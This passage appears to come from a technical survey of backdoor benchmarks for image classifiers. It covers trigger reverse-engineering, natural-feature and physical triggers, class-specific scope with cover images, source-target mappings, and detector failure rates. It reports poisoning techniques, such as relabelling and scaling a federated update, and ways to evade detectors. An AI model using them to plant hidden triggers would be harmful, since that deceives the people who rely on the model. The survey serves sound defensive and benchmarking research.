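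where $\bar a$ is the average of $A(F(x))$ over the available clean images. In words, it overwrites a few features of an ordinary image with the values that transformed images have on average, and checks whether the model now answers $t$. Three constraints keep the search from finding trivial solutions:

- The transformed image $F(x)$ must stay close to the original.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values for all transformed images.
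- The mask may cover only about 5% of the features.

The program alternates between improving $F$ and improving $m$. It reports a backdoor if overwriting the features sends more than 80% of the images to the suspected class. The small-mask assumption remains, but it now applies to the features, where it fits a much wider range of triggers.

For the main test, Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for each of four attacks, and gave every detector ten clean images per class. The table shows the share of the 40 models that each method judged correctly; random guessing would score about 50%. K-arm is another method that searches for patches.

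| Trigger | TABOR | K-arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 55% | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| WaNet | 50% | 73% | 78% | 93% |
| Input-Aware | 50% | 55% | 58% | 95% |

K-arm detected all of the patch triggers but none of the filter triggers. FeatureRE was 90% accurate on smaller sets of WaNet models trained on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and its average over the six sets was 93%. It also detected four of five SSBA models on ImageNet and flagged none of five clean models.

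These are good results, but the sets are small and come from the method's own developers. A builder who knows the method can also work against it. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added a training term that tied the backdoor features to the ordinary ones, accuracy at detecting patches fell from 98% to 65%, though the backdoored models also lost about seven percentage points of clean accuracy. Wang, Mei and colleagues didn't test the sunset attack or any other style transfer. The method requires $F(x)$ to stay close to $x$, which suits faint triggers but may well make it harder to detect a change as drastic as jaguar fur.

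### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence that whole-image triggers can be detected comes from convolutional networks attacked with filters, warps and per-image marks. The evidence is much weaker for strong style transfer and for vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and use "attention heads" to decide which tiles to combine. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that defences that work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on transformers. Most defences designed for transformers look for odd attention patterns, and these work well only against patch triggers.

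In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to extend the attention approach to blended triggers. A patch pulls nearly all heads to the same spot, while a blended pattern affects them unevenly, so that some concentrate on a few tiles and others spread out. DetectViT measures both effects and flags an image if either is more than three standard deviations above the average for as few as 64 clean images. Its best-known result, catching all triggered images with 0.17% false alarms, comes from a patch attack. Only one of the four attacks in the main experiments used a blended trigger, on a captioning model, and none used a filter, style or warp. The method also requires a triggered image, so it can't be used to check a finished model for a backdoor before someone uses the model.

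Karayalçin and colleagues report more encouraging results. They took transformers with successful backdoors, including blends, warps and per-image triggers, and averaged the difference between each model's internal activity on triggered and clean versions of the same images to get a single direction per model. Removing that direction from the weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear failure was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. The direction looks a lot like the constant features that FeatureRE exploits.

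Computing the direction requires the trigger, so the method can't serve as a detector. Karayalçin and colleagues also doubt that searches for particular backdoor neurons work well in transformers, where a feature may not correspond to a single neuron. For two subtle triggers, WaNet and one that reduces the number of colours, they propose a test that uses only the model's weights.

*InverTune* (2025) still searches for a pixel mask and a pattern, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that the search can reconstruct even global transformations. One mask and one pattern can't reproduce a warp exactly, so the search can at best find a substitute with a similar effect on the model. A substitute may be enough to repair the model, which is the purpose of *InverTune*, but not for a benchmark that tests whether the trigger was identified.

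Whole-image triggers also respond very differently to defences. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-50 models on ImageNet. Retraining on a little clean data removed the WaNet backdoor completely but left a blended one working 99.9% of the time. STRIP, a defence that lays other pictures over an incoming image and flags it if the model's answer doesn't change, was more effective against the blended attack. It cut that attack's success rate to 26.5% but left WaNet's at 79.9%, probably because the overlaid pictures break WaNet's warp, so the answer changes as it would for a clean image.

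Lee and colleagues also built a whole-image trigger that works without editing any training images. They looked for a common pattern in the images' low frequencies, meaning the broad layout of light and colour, and relabelled the 3% of training images closest to it. To set off the backdoor, they replaced a test image's low frequencies with this pattern. On ResNet-50, the attack still worked at least 99.8% of the time after each of five repair methods, but on the smaller ResNet-18, simple retraining cut its success rate to 3%. They tested repair methods and methods that screen individual images, but not scanners that judge whether a finished model has a backdoor.

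## Natural-feature triggers

A natural-feature trigger is an object, such as a fork, that already appears in some training photographs. A builder can plant the backdoor by relabelling those photographs, without changing any pixels. Casper and colleagues planted four of these triggers in the same ImageNet network as their patch and style triggers, and kept another four secret for a competition in 2024.

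### Relabelling photographs instead of editing them

The builder runs an object detector, a network that finds and names the objects in a picture, over the training set. Photographs in which it reports a fork then get the target label, which in this case was "cicada". If $R$ is the set of relabelled photographs, training means choosing $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i\notin R}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{i\in R}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,t\big).$$

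This formula has no trigger function $T$, because nobody adds anything to an image. To measure the attack success rate, the evaluator needs held-out photographs that already contain a fork, and counts how many the model classifies as cicadas. The evaluator can't test the same photograph with and without the trigger, as they could with a patch.

Casper and colleagues relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each natural-feature trigger, or roughly 850 images. That is twice the rate they used for patches and styles. The rate matters more for natural features because a builder can paste a smiley into any number of photographs but can't relabel more photographs of forks than the dataset contains. Relabelling a photograph also removes a correct example of its true class, and most of the losses fall on classes where forks are common.

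They also chose trigger objects that aren't ImageNet classes. If they had used bananas, which are a class, the training set would have contained many bananas labelled "banana" and others labelled "cicada", so a photograph of a banana would have had two competing answers. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper gave the more general reason that new and distinct triggers make it possible to check later whether a tool has found them.

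### Low success rates and their possible causes

The four natural-feature backdoors worked on only 30.8% to 42.8% of the validation images with the trigger, compared with 82% to 100% for the patches and styles. The natural features had twice as many poisoned images as the other triggers, so a relative shortage can't explain the gap. On AXRP, Casper suggested that the causes were the object detector's mistakes and the variety in the objects' shapes, orientations and positions, but he hadn't tested either explanation.

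Detector errors can affect both training and evaluation. If the detector finds a fork where there is none, the network trains on a photograph labeled "cicada" that doesn't contain the trigger. If it misses a fork, the photograph keeps its true label, which weakens the link between forks and "cicada". And if the same detector picks the validation images, some of them won't contain the trigger, so classifying them correctly counts as a failed attack. This last effect can't easily explain the whole gap, because even with a perfect backdoor, more than half of the detections would have to be false to bring the success rate down to 42.8%. Checking the validation images by hand would show how many are false.

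Another plausible cause of natural triggers' low success is that the objects can be small or partly hidden. The benchmark's patches are always the same size and never hidden, while a fork may be a few thin lines at the edge of a plate. *ConSeg* (2025), which is about models that label every pixel of a scene, also attributes the low success of natural triggers to a weaker signal, but the passage that makes this claim includes no test of it.

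Another conjecture is that the trigger competes with features of the true class. A photograph of a plate with a fork on it still shows a plate, and the network has trained on many correctly labelled plates. But patches also leave most of the original object visible, and they work, so this competition probably matters only when the trigger is already weak. Style transfer would face less competition, because it sometimes removes much of what identifies the original object.

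### Physical objects as triggers

Position is the only cause that researchers have tested directly, and they tested it on faces. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven ordinary objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs, 535 of them without a trigger. They then retrained the last layers of three face recognition networks on training sets in which 25% of the photographs showed one trigger and were labelled as the same target person.

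Six of the seven objects worked well. Their success rates were between 94% and 100% on all three networks, except that white tape reached only 81% on one network. The success rates for earrings were only 58% to 85%, and clean accuracy with them fell as low as 63%.

Size wasn't the problem, since the tattoos were about as small as the earrings. Wenger and colleagues therefore moved the earrings around in the photographs by digital editing and trained new models for each position. The success rate fell as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. The same thing happened with other objects:

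| Trigger | Success rate on the face | Success rate off the face |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% |

Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the answer showed that the networks relied on the middle of the face, even when the earring was the trigger. This is good evidence that position matters in face recognition. It also lends some support to the idea that scattered positions weakened the fork trigger, but ImageNet photographs don't have a consistently centered feature like the face.

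Wenger and colleagues trained models on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in digitally, and found that the real objects then triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. A benchmark builder can therefore avoid some of the work of taking thousands of photographs by poisoning the training set with edited images and taking real photographs only for testing.

The physical triggers were also hard to detect. Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the models with the dot trigger, 30% with white tape and 10% with sunglasses, but none with a tattoo or bandana. STRIP caught between 11% and 41% of the triggered images, depending on the object. Wenger and colleagues explain that bold digital patterns stay visible when STRIP lays another picture over them, while real objects tend to blend into that picture. They also found that photographs with and without a physical trigger activated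 many of the same neurons, which undermines defences that look for separate groups of activations. These results come from models with ten people as classes and an unusually high poisoning rate, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

### Finding triggers in existing datasets

Many photographs in public datasets already show several objects together. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) built a method for finding objects that occur with enough others to serve as triggers. They applied it to ImageNet and to Open Images, which has human-checked labels for the various objects in each photograph. ImageNet normally has one label per photograph, so they generated the extra labels with software.

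The method treats the dataset as a network of objects. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of photographs that contain both object $i$ and object $j$, and draw a link of that weight between the two. It then works as follows:

1. Drop links below a threshold, which was 15 photographs in the main search.
2. Rank the objects by centrality, a measure of how well connected they are. One version, betweenness, counts how often an object lies on the shortest route between two others.
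3. Take a highly ranked object as the trigger and list the classes linked to it.
4. From that list, choose as large a group as possible in which no two classes are linked to each other. Finding the largest group exactly is computationally hard, so the program approximates it.
5. Keep the trigger only if it has at least five such classes, each with 200 photographs without the trigger and 50 with it.

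The fourth step keeps classes from acting as accidental cues for one another. For example, if jeans were the trigger and guitars often appeared with scarves, a network might learn to connect scarves, rather than jeans, with the target label. The researchers also removed triggers such as "human hand", because people who appear in photographs by accident would set off the backdoor.

The triggers they found included jeans, which appear with classes such as guitar, motorcycle and umbrella, and a chain-link fence, which appears with tigers, cougars and other animals. For the three most central Open Images triggers, they relabelled 20% of the training photographs and retrained networks that had already learned ImageNet. The trigger then worked 68% of the time, and clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. When they skipped the fourth step, the trigger's success fell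 to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%, so overlap between classes mostly harms clean accuracy.

These results may also help explain the low success rates in the ImageNet benchmark. People had checked the Open Images labels, so detector errors should have mattered much less, and the share of relabelled photographs was 300 times higher. Even so, the triggers succeeded much less often than patches do. The networks recognised the trigger about as often as they recognised an ordinary class, so a natural object may be about as hard to learn as any other category.

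Wenger and colleagues tested the same four defences as in the face experiments, and again none worked. Neural Cleanse identified the right target in 16% of the models, and STRIP caught 4% of the poisoned data. A method that screens the training set for images that cause unusual activity inside the model found about 65% of the relabelled photographs. Removing them and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average, apparently because the remaining third was enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

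### "Semantic" backdoors

Some papers call natural-feature triggers "semantic". *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for backdoors that work on digitally unmodified images, whether the feature occurs naturally or someone brings it into the scene. In its experiments, a CIFAR-10 network was made to classify cars with a chosen feature as birds. The feature was green paint (30 images in the dataset), a racing stripe (21) or a wall with vertical stripes behind the car (12).

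So few examples were enough because the attacker could alter the model directly as well as the labels. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker was one of 100 participants and multiplied its changes by 100 so that they survived the averaging. A single such update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, while relabelling alone failed in the same single-round test. The researchers held out three images per trigger and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, so the results mostly show whether the network recognises those three scenes, rather than green cars in general.

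Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker all the training images with the trigger feature. They report that when other participants have similar images with correct labels, the attack still succeeds but the backdoor fades faster. Correctly labelled forks that a detector missed might have a similar effect.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic" differently. The researchers add whole images of an unrelated kind to one class, for example putting all the images from a group of CIFAR-100 classes into a single CIFAR-10 class. The trigger is the entire subject of the picture rather than an object next to something else, so the picture has no true label among the model's classes to compete with the trigger. The backdoors' success rate was nearly as high as the models' accuracy on ordinary images. This fits the competition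 hypothesis, though a trigger that fills the image is also easier to learn for other reasons.

Berta and colleagues scored detectors by adding the share of backdoored models they flagged to the share of clean models they passed, then subtracting one, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. On normally trained models, K-Arm, which searches for trigger patches, scored 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on ten ImageNet classes. Their own method, which compares the suspect model with a small pool of clean and backdoored ones, scored up to 0.86 on both. It requires the clean training data and the full training recipe, which most benchmarks don't assume a defender has.

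### Newer triggers from generated images

Much recent work uses image generators instead of collecting photographs. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes an early system that inserts trigger objects automatically. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) gave an editing model instructions such as "add black sunglasses to this person" and manually discarded results with visible flaws. They used sunglasses as the trigger for a hair colour classifier and a small blue cap symbol above stop signs for a traffic sign classifier.

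Herath and colleagues argue that tests that use only patch triggers make defences look better than they are. Their attack also targets federated learning, and it adds several training terms to help the backdoor get past the server's filters, so its success doesn't measure the effect of the trigger alone. Edited sunglasses, however realistic, are also not natural features in the strict sense.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, leave the training images unchanged and use a program to choose the feature. They train a generator with a switch that produces two versions of each class, and a second network to tell the versions apart. The second network then scores the real training images, and the attacker relabels the highest-scoring ones. The resulting feature might be a background colour instead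 of an object. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.5% of the images outside the target class gave a success rate of 97.9% and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Label-only poisoning can therefore be very effective if the feature is easy to separate from everything else. But the test images in these experiments came from the generator, which added the feature to them. Xu and colleagues relate the two stages with a bound:

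$$\text{attack success rate}\;\ge\;1-\delta-\varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ is how often the trained model fails to give the target label to real images of the selected kind, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the generated test images differ from those real ones. A builder who tests on unedited photographs of that kind avoids $\varepsilon$ but has to find enough of them.

### What natural features test, and what they cost

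Forks differ from photograph to photograph, unlike a pasted smiley, which has the same basic design every time. To identify the fork trigger, a tool has to recover a kind of object without relying on a repeated pattern or traces of editing. Casper argued on AXRP that this makes natural-feature triggers the most relevant of the three families to practical debugging, because networks also learn such associations from biased data, for example between tennis balls and dogs.

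In return, the builder gives up a lot of control. The builder can't enlarge the forks by two percentage points and keep everything else the same, as the experiments with patch size did. Selecting photographs with large or central forks is possible, but each filter shrinks an already limited supply. The photographs also show the fork's surroundings, so a network may learn to recognize a table setting as readily as a fork.

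Common natural triggers also cause a problem after training, because ordinary test photographs may contain them, and the backdoor then lowers clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that earlier label-only attacks often lost more than eight percentage points of clean accuracy, averaged over six datasets, before their success rate passed 50%. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also argues that backdoors triggered by naturally occurring combinations of objects aren't backdoors in the traditional sense, because its definition requires that an attacker can turn a clean image into a triggered one, though a benchmark builder can do without that ability.

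Weak backdoors make a tool's failures harder to interpret. If a tool doesn't find the fork trigger, the tool may be poor, or the network may have learned the trigger so weakly that it fails on most photographs containing a fork.

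## Universal and class-specific scope

Casper and colleagues included both universal and class-specific triggers in their ImageNet benchmark. A universal trigger, such as a fork, should work on any photograph. A class-specific trigger should work only on photographs of one class, such as wallets for the green star. They made half of their patch and style triggers universal and half class-specific, because some failures of neural networks come from a single confusing feature and others from a new combination of features. All four published natural-feature triggers are universal.

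### Source sets and firing rates

In a classifier with $K$ classes, a universal backdoor with target class $t$ has the source set $\{x : y(x)\neq t\}$, where $y(x)$ is the true class of the image $x$. A class-specific backdoor has the source set $\{x : y(x)=s\}$, for a single source class $s$. The classifier should give triggered images outside the source set their true labels. For a universal backdoor, these are only the images of the target class, whose true label is already $t$. For a class-specific backdoor, they also include images of the $K-2$ classes other than $s$ and $t$, and the builder has to train and test the classifier to label these correctly despite the trigger.

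The attack success rate covers only the source set, so it can't distinguish a backdoor specific to trucks from a universal one. Both might score 95% on trucks. For a class-specific backdoor, the evaluator therefore has to report a second rate beside it:

$$\text{off-source firing rate}=\Pr[\hat y(T(x))=t \mid y\notin\{s,t\}].$$

Universal backdoors have a milder version of the same problem, because a high average success rate can hide classes on which the trigger fails. On ImageNet, the average could be 98% even if the trigger never worked on about 20 of the 1,000 classes.

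Casper and colleagues' table gives a success rate for each trigger, but not how often the class-specific ones fire on images from other classes. The class-specific success rates also rest on few images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the 82% for wood grain, which works only on ladles, means 41 out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 90%. The other three class-specific triggers scored between 92% and 98%, much like the universal patches and styles. But each trigger had only one scope, so we can't tell from these figures whether scope made a difference.

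### Three meanings of "universal"

The names for the two scopes vary. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, call them "source-agnostic" and "source-specific". Abad and colleagues use the same terms in their survey of defences, though their definitions misprint "source-agnostic" for both. Reese and colleagues use "global" and "class-conditional". Casper and colleagues call their class-specific triggers "class universal" because the triggers work on any image of the source class.

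"Universal" can also describe the trigger's appearance. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls a trigger universal if it is the same on every image and sample-specific if it varies between images. This sense is independent of scope. The green star has one design but works on only one class, while the Input-Aware attack generates a different pattern for each image and can still work on images of any class.

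"Universal" could also mean that the backdoor can reach any target class, which *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls "full-target".

### Why a class-specific backdoor needs cover images

Pasting the green star onto photographs of wallets and relabelling them "orangutan" is the obvious way to make the star turn wallets into orangutans, but it gives every star in the training set the same label. The rule "a star means orangutan" therefore fits the data just as well as "a star on a wallet means orangutan", and nothing in the loss favours the second.

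Tang and colleagues measured how far such a backdoor spreads. They used the German traffic signs, with 43 classes and 39,209 training images, and pasted a small box onto images from between one and ten classes. The table gives some of their results, averaged over five runs:

| Poisoned images | Source classes | Success rate on the source classes | Share of triggered images from all classes sent to the target |
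|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| 400 | 1 | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 400 | 2 | 99.4% | 69.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.7% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 99.4% | 95.8% |

The last column seems to include the source and target classes, so it somewhat overstates the spread to other classes. Still, poisoning a single class produced a backdoor whose scope was between class-specific and universal. The scope changed quickly as more classes were poisoned, but only slowly as more images were added from the same class. A benchmark builder who wants a universal backdoor would therefore do better to poison images from many classes.

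The researchers also put the box on random pictures that belonged to none of the 43 classes, and the networks classified at least 98.7% of these as the target class. So the networks had learned to react to the box by itself. On real signs from other classes, the sign's own features presumably often outweighed the box.

Cover images break the tie between the two rules. They are images from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their true labels. If $C$ is the set of images used as cover, they add a third sum to the training loss, beside those for the clean and the poisoned images:

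$$\sum_{k\in C}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_k)),y_k\big).$$

A network that outputs $t$ whenever it detects the trigger now makes this sum large. To make all three sums small, it has to base its output on both the trigger and the rest of the image. The non-working triggers that TrojAI put on other classes have the same effect.

A small number of cover images is enough to largely confine a backdoor to its source class. Tang and colleagues kept the poisoned images at 2% of the training set, all from one source class, and varied the share of cover images from 0.1% to 1%. With 0.1%, or about 40 images, the networks misclassified 12.1% of the triggered images from other classes. Without cover images, a similar amount of poison had sent around 60% of all triggered images to the target class. With 0.6% cover images, the misclassification rate for other classes fell to 4.8%, and adding more made almost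 no difference. The success rate on the source class stayed between 96% and 98% throughout.

Even the last few per cent may not be due to the backdoor. Tang and colleagues call these images misclassified but don't say which class the networks chose. If they counted every kind of error, ordinary mistakes could explain most of the remainder, since the same networks misclassified about 3.5% of clean images.

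A backdoor labeled class-specific is easier to detect if its trigger also works on other classes. In a small test with five models, Tang and colleagues found that the patch reconstructed by Neural Cleanse shrank as the trigger worked on more classes, and began to stand out when the trigger worked on about half of all images. Backdoors planted without cover images work on more than that share of images, even with a single source class. If a benchmark listed these backdoors as class-specific, a tool that can find only universal triggers would seem to detect both kinds.

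### How many images one class can supply

For each class-specific trigger, Casper and colleagues added one cover image for every poisoned image. Their poisoning rate of one in 3,000 can't be a fraction of the source class alone, because ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class and that rate would poison less than half an image.

It presumably refers to the whole training set, which gives about 427 poisoned images per trigger. For a class-specific trigger, all of them must come from the source class, so about a third of the wallet images would carry a green star and the label "orangutan". If these copies replaced the originals, the network would have a third fewer correct examples of wallets and might get worse at recognising ordinary ones. Overall clean accuracy would barely change, since wallets make up a thousandth of the test images. A builder can check for this by reporting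 clean accuracy for the source class separately.

The cover images would be spread much more thinly. If Casper and colleagues drew 427 of them at random from the other 999 classes, about 65% of those classes would have had none. The network would have to learn from the remaining 35% that the star alone should not change its prediction. That may well work, since Tang and colleagues took their cover images from only two classes in most of their traffic sign experiments. But traffic signs look far more alike than ImageNet's classes do. Only a measured off-source firing rate could show whether the green star is specific to wallets.

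### Conditions on place and colour

In TrojAI's second round, NIST varied whether a trigger attacked one, two or all classes. A backdoor can also depend on more than the class of the image. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) later announced that triggers could be made to fire only under certain conditions and that one model could contain several triggers. Reese and colleagues call TrojAI's polygons that fire only in the bottom left "spatial-conditional" and those that fire only when red "spectral-conditional". A condition can also require the trigger to be in the background.

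These conditions call for the same remedy as a source class. Suppose a builder wants a red triangle to work only at the lower left of a stop sign. The training set then needs correctly labelled images such as these:

- a red triangle at the lower left of a yield sign
- a red triangle at the upper right of a stop sign
- a blue triangle at the lower left of a stop sign.

Each example breaks exactly one condition. Without examples of blue triangles on stop signs, the network could ignore colour, and a blue triangle would probably set off the backdoor too. A blue triangle at the upper right of a yield sign would help little, because the network could get it right by checking any one of the three conditions. The evaluator also has to measure a separate firing rate for each kind of near miss.

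WaNet's noise mode and the borrowed triggers of the Input-Aware attack use the same idea to control which patterns work, rather than which classes.

A trigger that always appears in the same place during training may still work elsewhere. Gu and colleagues always put their bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a digit, but they didn't train the network to ignore bright pixels elsewhere. TrojAI can also define the trigger's required place relative to the sign, and in the early rounds the sign's position varied between images. The lower left of the sign then covers different pixels in different images, so searching for one mask that works on every image may be difficult even when starting from the right source class.

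### The cost of searching by pairs

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger once for each possible target, so a model with $K$ classes takes $K$ runs. That is enough for a universal trigger, but a class-specific trigger works on only one of the $K-1$ possible source classes. On ImageNet, even the exact patch that the builder planted would send only about 0.1% of the images to the target, far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires.

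The defender can instead search with images of one source class at a time. Each of the $K$ possible targets then has $K-1$ possible sources, so the number of runs is

$$K\times(K-1)=K(K-1).$$

Searching for a class-specific trigger takes one run for each pair of source and target classes, instead of one for each target class. That means 90 runs instead of 10 for CIFAR-10, 1,806 instead of 43 for the traffic signs, and 999,000 instead of 1,000 for ImageNet. If each run took a minute, the ImageNet search would take almost two years instead of 17 hours. A trigger with two source classes wouldn't lengthen the search, since images of either class would be enough to find it.

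Searching by pairs would also produce more false alarms. If the patch sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would be small enough for Neural Cleanse to flag by chance. In a model with 1,000 classes, a search by class would flag 23 classes, while a search by pairs would flag nearly 23,000 of the 999,000 pairs. The defender would therefore need a stricter threshold, which makes it easier to miss a real backdoor.

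The Neural Cleanse paper considered a faster, divide-and-conquer search that, according to Tang and colleagues, would need on the order of $K\log_2 K$ runs, or about 10,000 for ImageNet. This search tests a large group of possible source classes together and keeps halving the group that contains the right one. It requires some sign of the trigger in the large group, even though only one class there responds to it. Tang and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse misses class-specific backdoors too often for this search to work, so the defender still needs on the order of $K^2$ runs.

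Most tools in the ImageNet benchmark didn't have to search for the source and target classes. Casper and colleagues already knew the target, and for class-specific triggers they ran the tools on images of the correct source class. The exceptions were feature visualisation methods, which build a picture from scratch and need no source image. Starting from a known pair is reasonable for testing whether people can recognise the reconstructed trigger, but it provides no evidence that a tool could find the pair by itself among 999,000 candidates.

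### How class-specific backdoors affect detectors

Tang and colleagues tested several defences on backdoors planted with cover images. On the traffic signs, they used 800 poisoned images from one source class and 400 cover images. To test Neural Cleanse, they trained 1,376 models, one for each combination of the 43 target classes and 32 trigger-position pairs.

Neural Cleanse flagged the true target in only 89 of these models (6.5%). It also flagged 3,096 of the 57,792 non-target classes (5.4%), so its result for a class gave almost no information about whether that class was the target.

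The other defences did badly too. Activation Clustering takes the network's internal activity for all images in a class and checks whether it falls into two groups. SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that most influenced the answer and pastes it onto other images to see if they are misclassified too. The table compares the false alarm rates of these methods, STRIP, and Tang and colleagues' own detector, SCAn, on the traffic signs when each method's threshold is set to catch 95% of the real cases.

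| Method | What it judges | Universal backdoor | Class-specific backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| Activation Clustering | Classes | 0% | 77.5% |
| SCAn | Classes | 0% | 0.15% |
| SentiNet | Single images | 0.08% | 82.6% |
| STRIP | Single images | 1.8% | 75.4% |
| SCAn | Single images | 0.20% | 0.32% |

SentiNet and STRIP both depend on the trigger working outside its original image. If SentiNet pastes a class-specific trigger onto a sign of another class, the trigger has no effect. STRIP overlays other pictures on the image, which blurs the source-class features that a class-specific trigger needs. Tang and colleagues gave STRIP an advantage by using only pictures of the source class, but it still raised false alarms on 54.2% of clean images. STRIP did better on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, where its false alarm rate was 21.6% in its normal form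 and 11.3% with this advantage.

Activation Clustering fails on class-specific backdoors for a different reason. With a universal backdoor, the trigger dominates the activations in the network's last internal layer, so triggered images form their own group within the target class. When the backdoor also depends on the source class, the triggered and clean images overlap, and splitting the activations into two clusters no longer separates them.

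SCAn deals with this overlap by using information from all the classes. Let $r$ be the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for an image. Tang and colleagues assume that

$$r=\mu_c+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the same for every image of class $c$, and $\varepsilon$ describes variation such as lighting or pose. They also assume that $\varepsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class. If this is true, a poisoned target class contains images with two different values of $\mu$, one for the genuine members and one for the triggered images. SCAn then works as follows:

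1. Estimate the distribution of $\varepsilon$ from a small set of clean images.
2. For each class, find the best way to split its training images into two groups with different values of $\mu$.
3. Calculate how much more likely the data are under two groups than under one.
4. Flag the class if this likelihood ratio is far above what is typical for the other classes.

Knowing how images normally vary within a class makes it possible to separate groups that seem to overlap. SCAn also avoids searching over pairs, because it tests each class once and doesn't require knowing where the extra images came from. It also worked on ImageNet and a large face dataset, with four triggers on each. In the basic setting, clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough for step 1. But with 1% clean data, SCAn began to miss targets once a model had eight or more triggers with different targets.

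These results are impressive, but SCAn has an easier task than most tools in a backdoor benchmark. It needs the poisoned training set, or at least a stream of incoming images, some of which carry the trigger. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably flag new ones. It can't work with only a finished model and a few clean images, because there are no triggered images to separate from the clean ones. Neural Cleanse is designed for that situation, so the table doesn't compare the two on equal terms.

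The assumption about variation can also fail. In the face data, classes for people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below poisoned ones. ImageNet classes that cover visibly different kinds of object might also score higher.

Liu and colleagues later listed SCAn among methods that need clean data and access to the model's internals, and don't cover sample-specific or invisible triggers. They were introducing a competing method and left SCAn out of their main experiments, which were limited to detectors that use only the model's outputs. Tang and colleagues had tested SCAn successfully on a Hello Kitty image blended in at 20% strength, but not on warps or per-image noise.

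Class-specific backdoors do not necessarily defeat detectors in general. Tang and colleagues chose defences designed for universal triggers, and Reese and colleagues found no sensitivity to any particular trigger configuration among the better detectors in TrojAI's September 2022 round.

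## Choosing the source and target classes

Scope determines how many classes a trigger should work on. The builder also has to choose those classes and the wrong class the model should output for each. We can write this choice as a mapping $g$, where $g(y)$ is the class the model should output for a triggered image whose true class is $y$.

### Mappings from source to target

The table shows the main mappings, using CIFAR-10 classes as examples.

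| Mapping | Diagram |
|---|---|
| All-to-one | any class + trigger → deer |
| One-to-one | truck + trigger → deer |
| One source, two targets | truck + red polygon → deer; truck + blue polygon → frog |
| Several one-to-one pairs | truck + polygon A → deer; cat + polygon B → ship |
| All-to-all | plane + trigger → car; car + trigger → bird; and so on, until truck + trigger → plane |

Most attacks and defences involve a single target class, according to *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set, via the Maximum Achievable Misclassification Fraction Statistic* (2019). For TrojAI, Reese and colleagues report up to four one-to-one triggers in a model, each with its own source and target. They could have planted more, but extra triggers make accidental misclassifications more likely. They also warn that triggers with different targets have to look different enough for the network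 to tell them apart.

Similar triggers may work less well when they have different target classes. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) planted ten triggers in each CIFAR-10 network, including a checkerboard patch and a slightly altered version of it. When all the triggers had the same target, both patches worked almost every time. When the targets were random, the patches' success rates fell to 52% and 42%, while most of the other triggers still worked well. The two patches probably interfered with each other, because the network couldn't map nearly identical patterns to different classes.

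An all-to-all backdoor usually moves each class to the next one, so that $g(y)=(y+1)\bmod K$ for classes numbered from 0 to $K-1$. The trigger is the same for every class, so the network must recognise the image's original class to give the planted answer. A network that often misclassifies clean images should therefore often get the planted answer wrong too. Li, He and colleagues found this pattern on 20 ImageNet classes. In a ResNet-50 with about 76% clean accuracy, the checkerboard trigger worked on 90% of images with an all-to-one mapping but on only 48% with all-to-all. In a vision transformer with 94% clean accuracy, the figures were 98% and 92%. The transformer had also been pretrained, which may have helped.

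### Random and fixed choices

Casper and colleagues drew the source and target classes for their ImageNet triggers uniformly at random. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, Mazeika and colleagues gave each network a random target class. NIST varied the target class in TrojAI's second round and recorded it for each model, but didn't make it one of the controlled factors.

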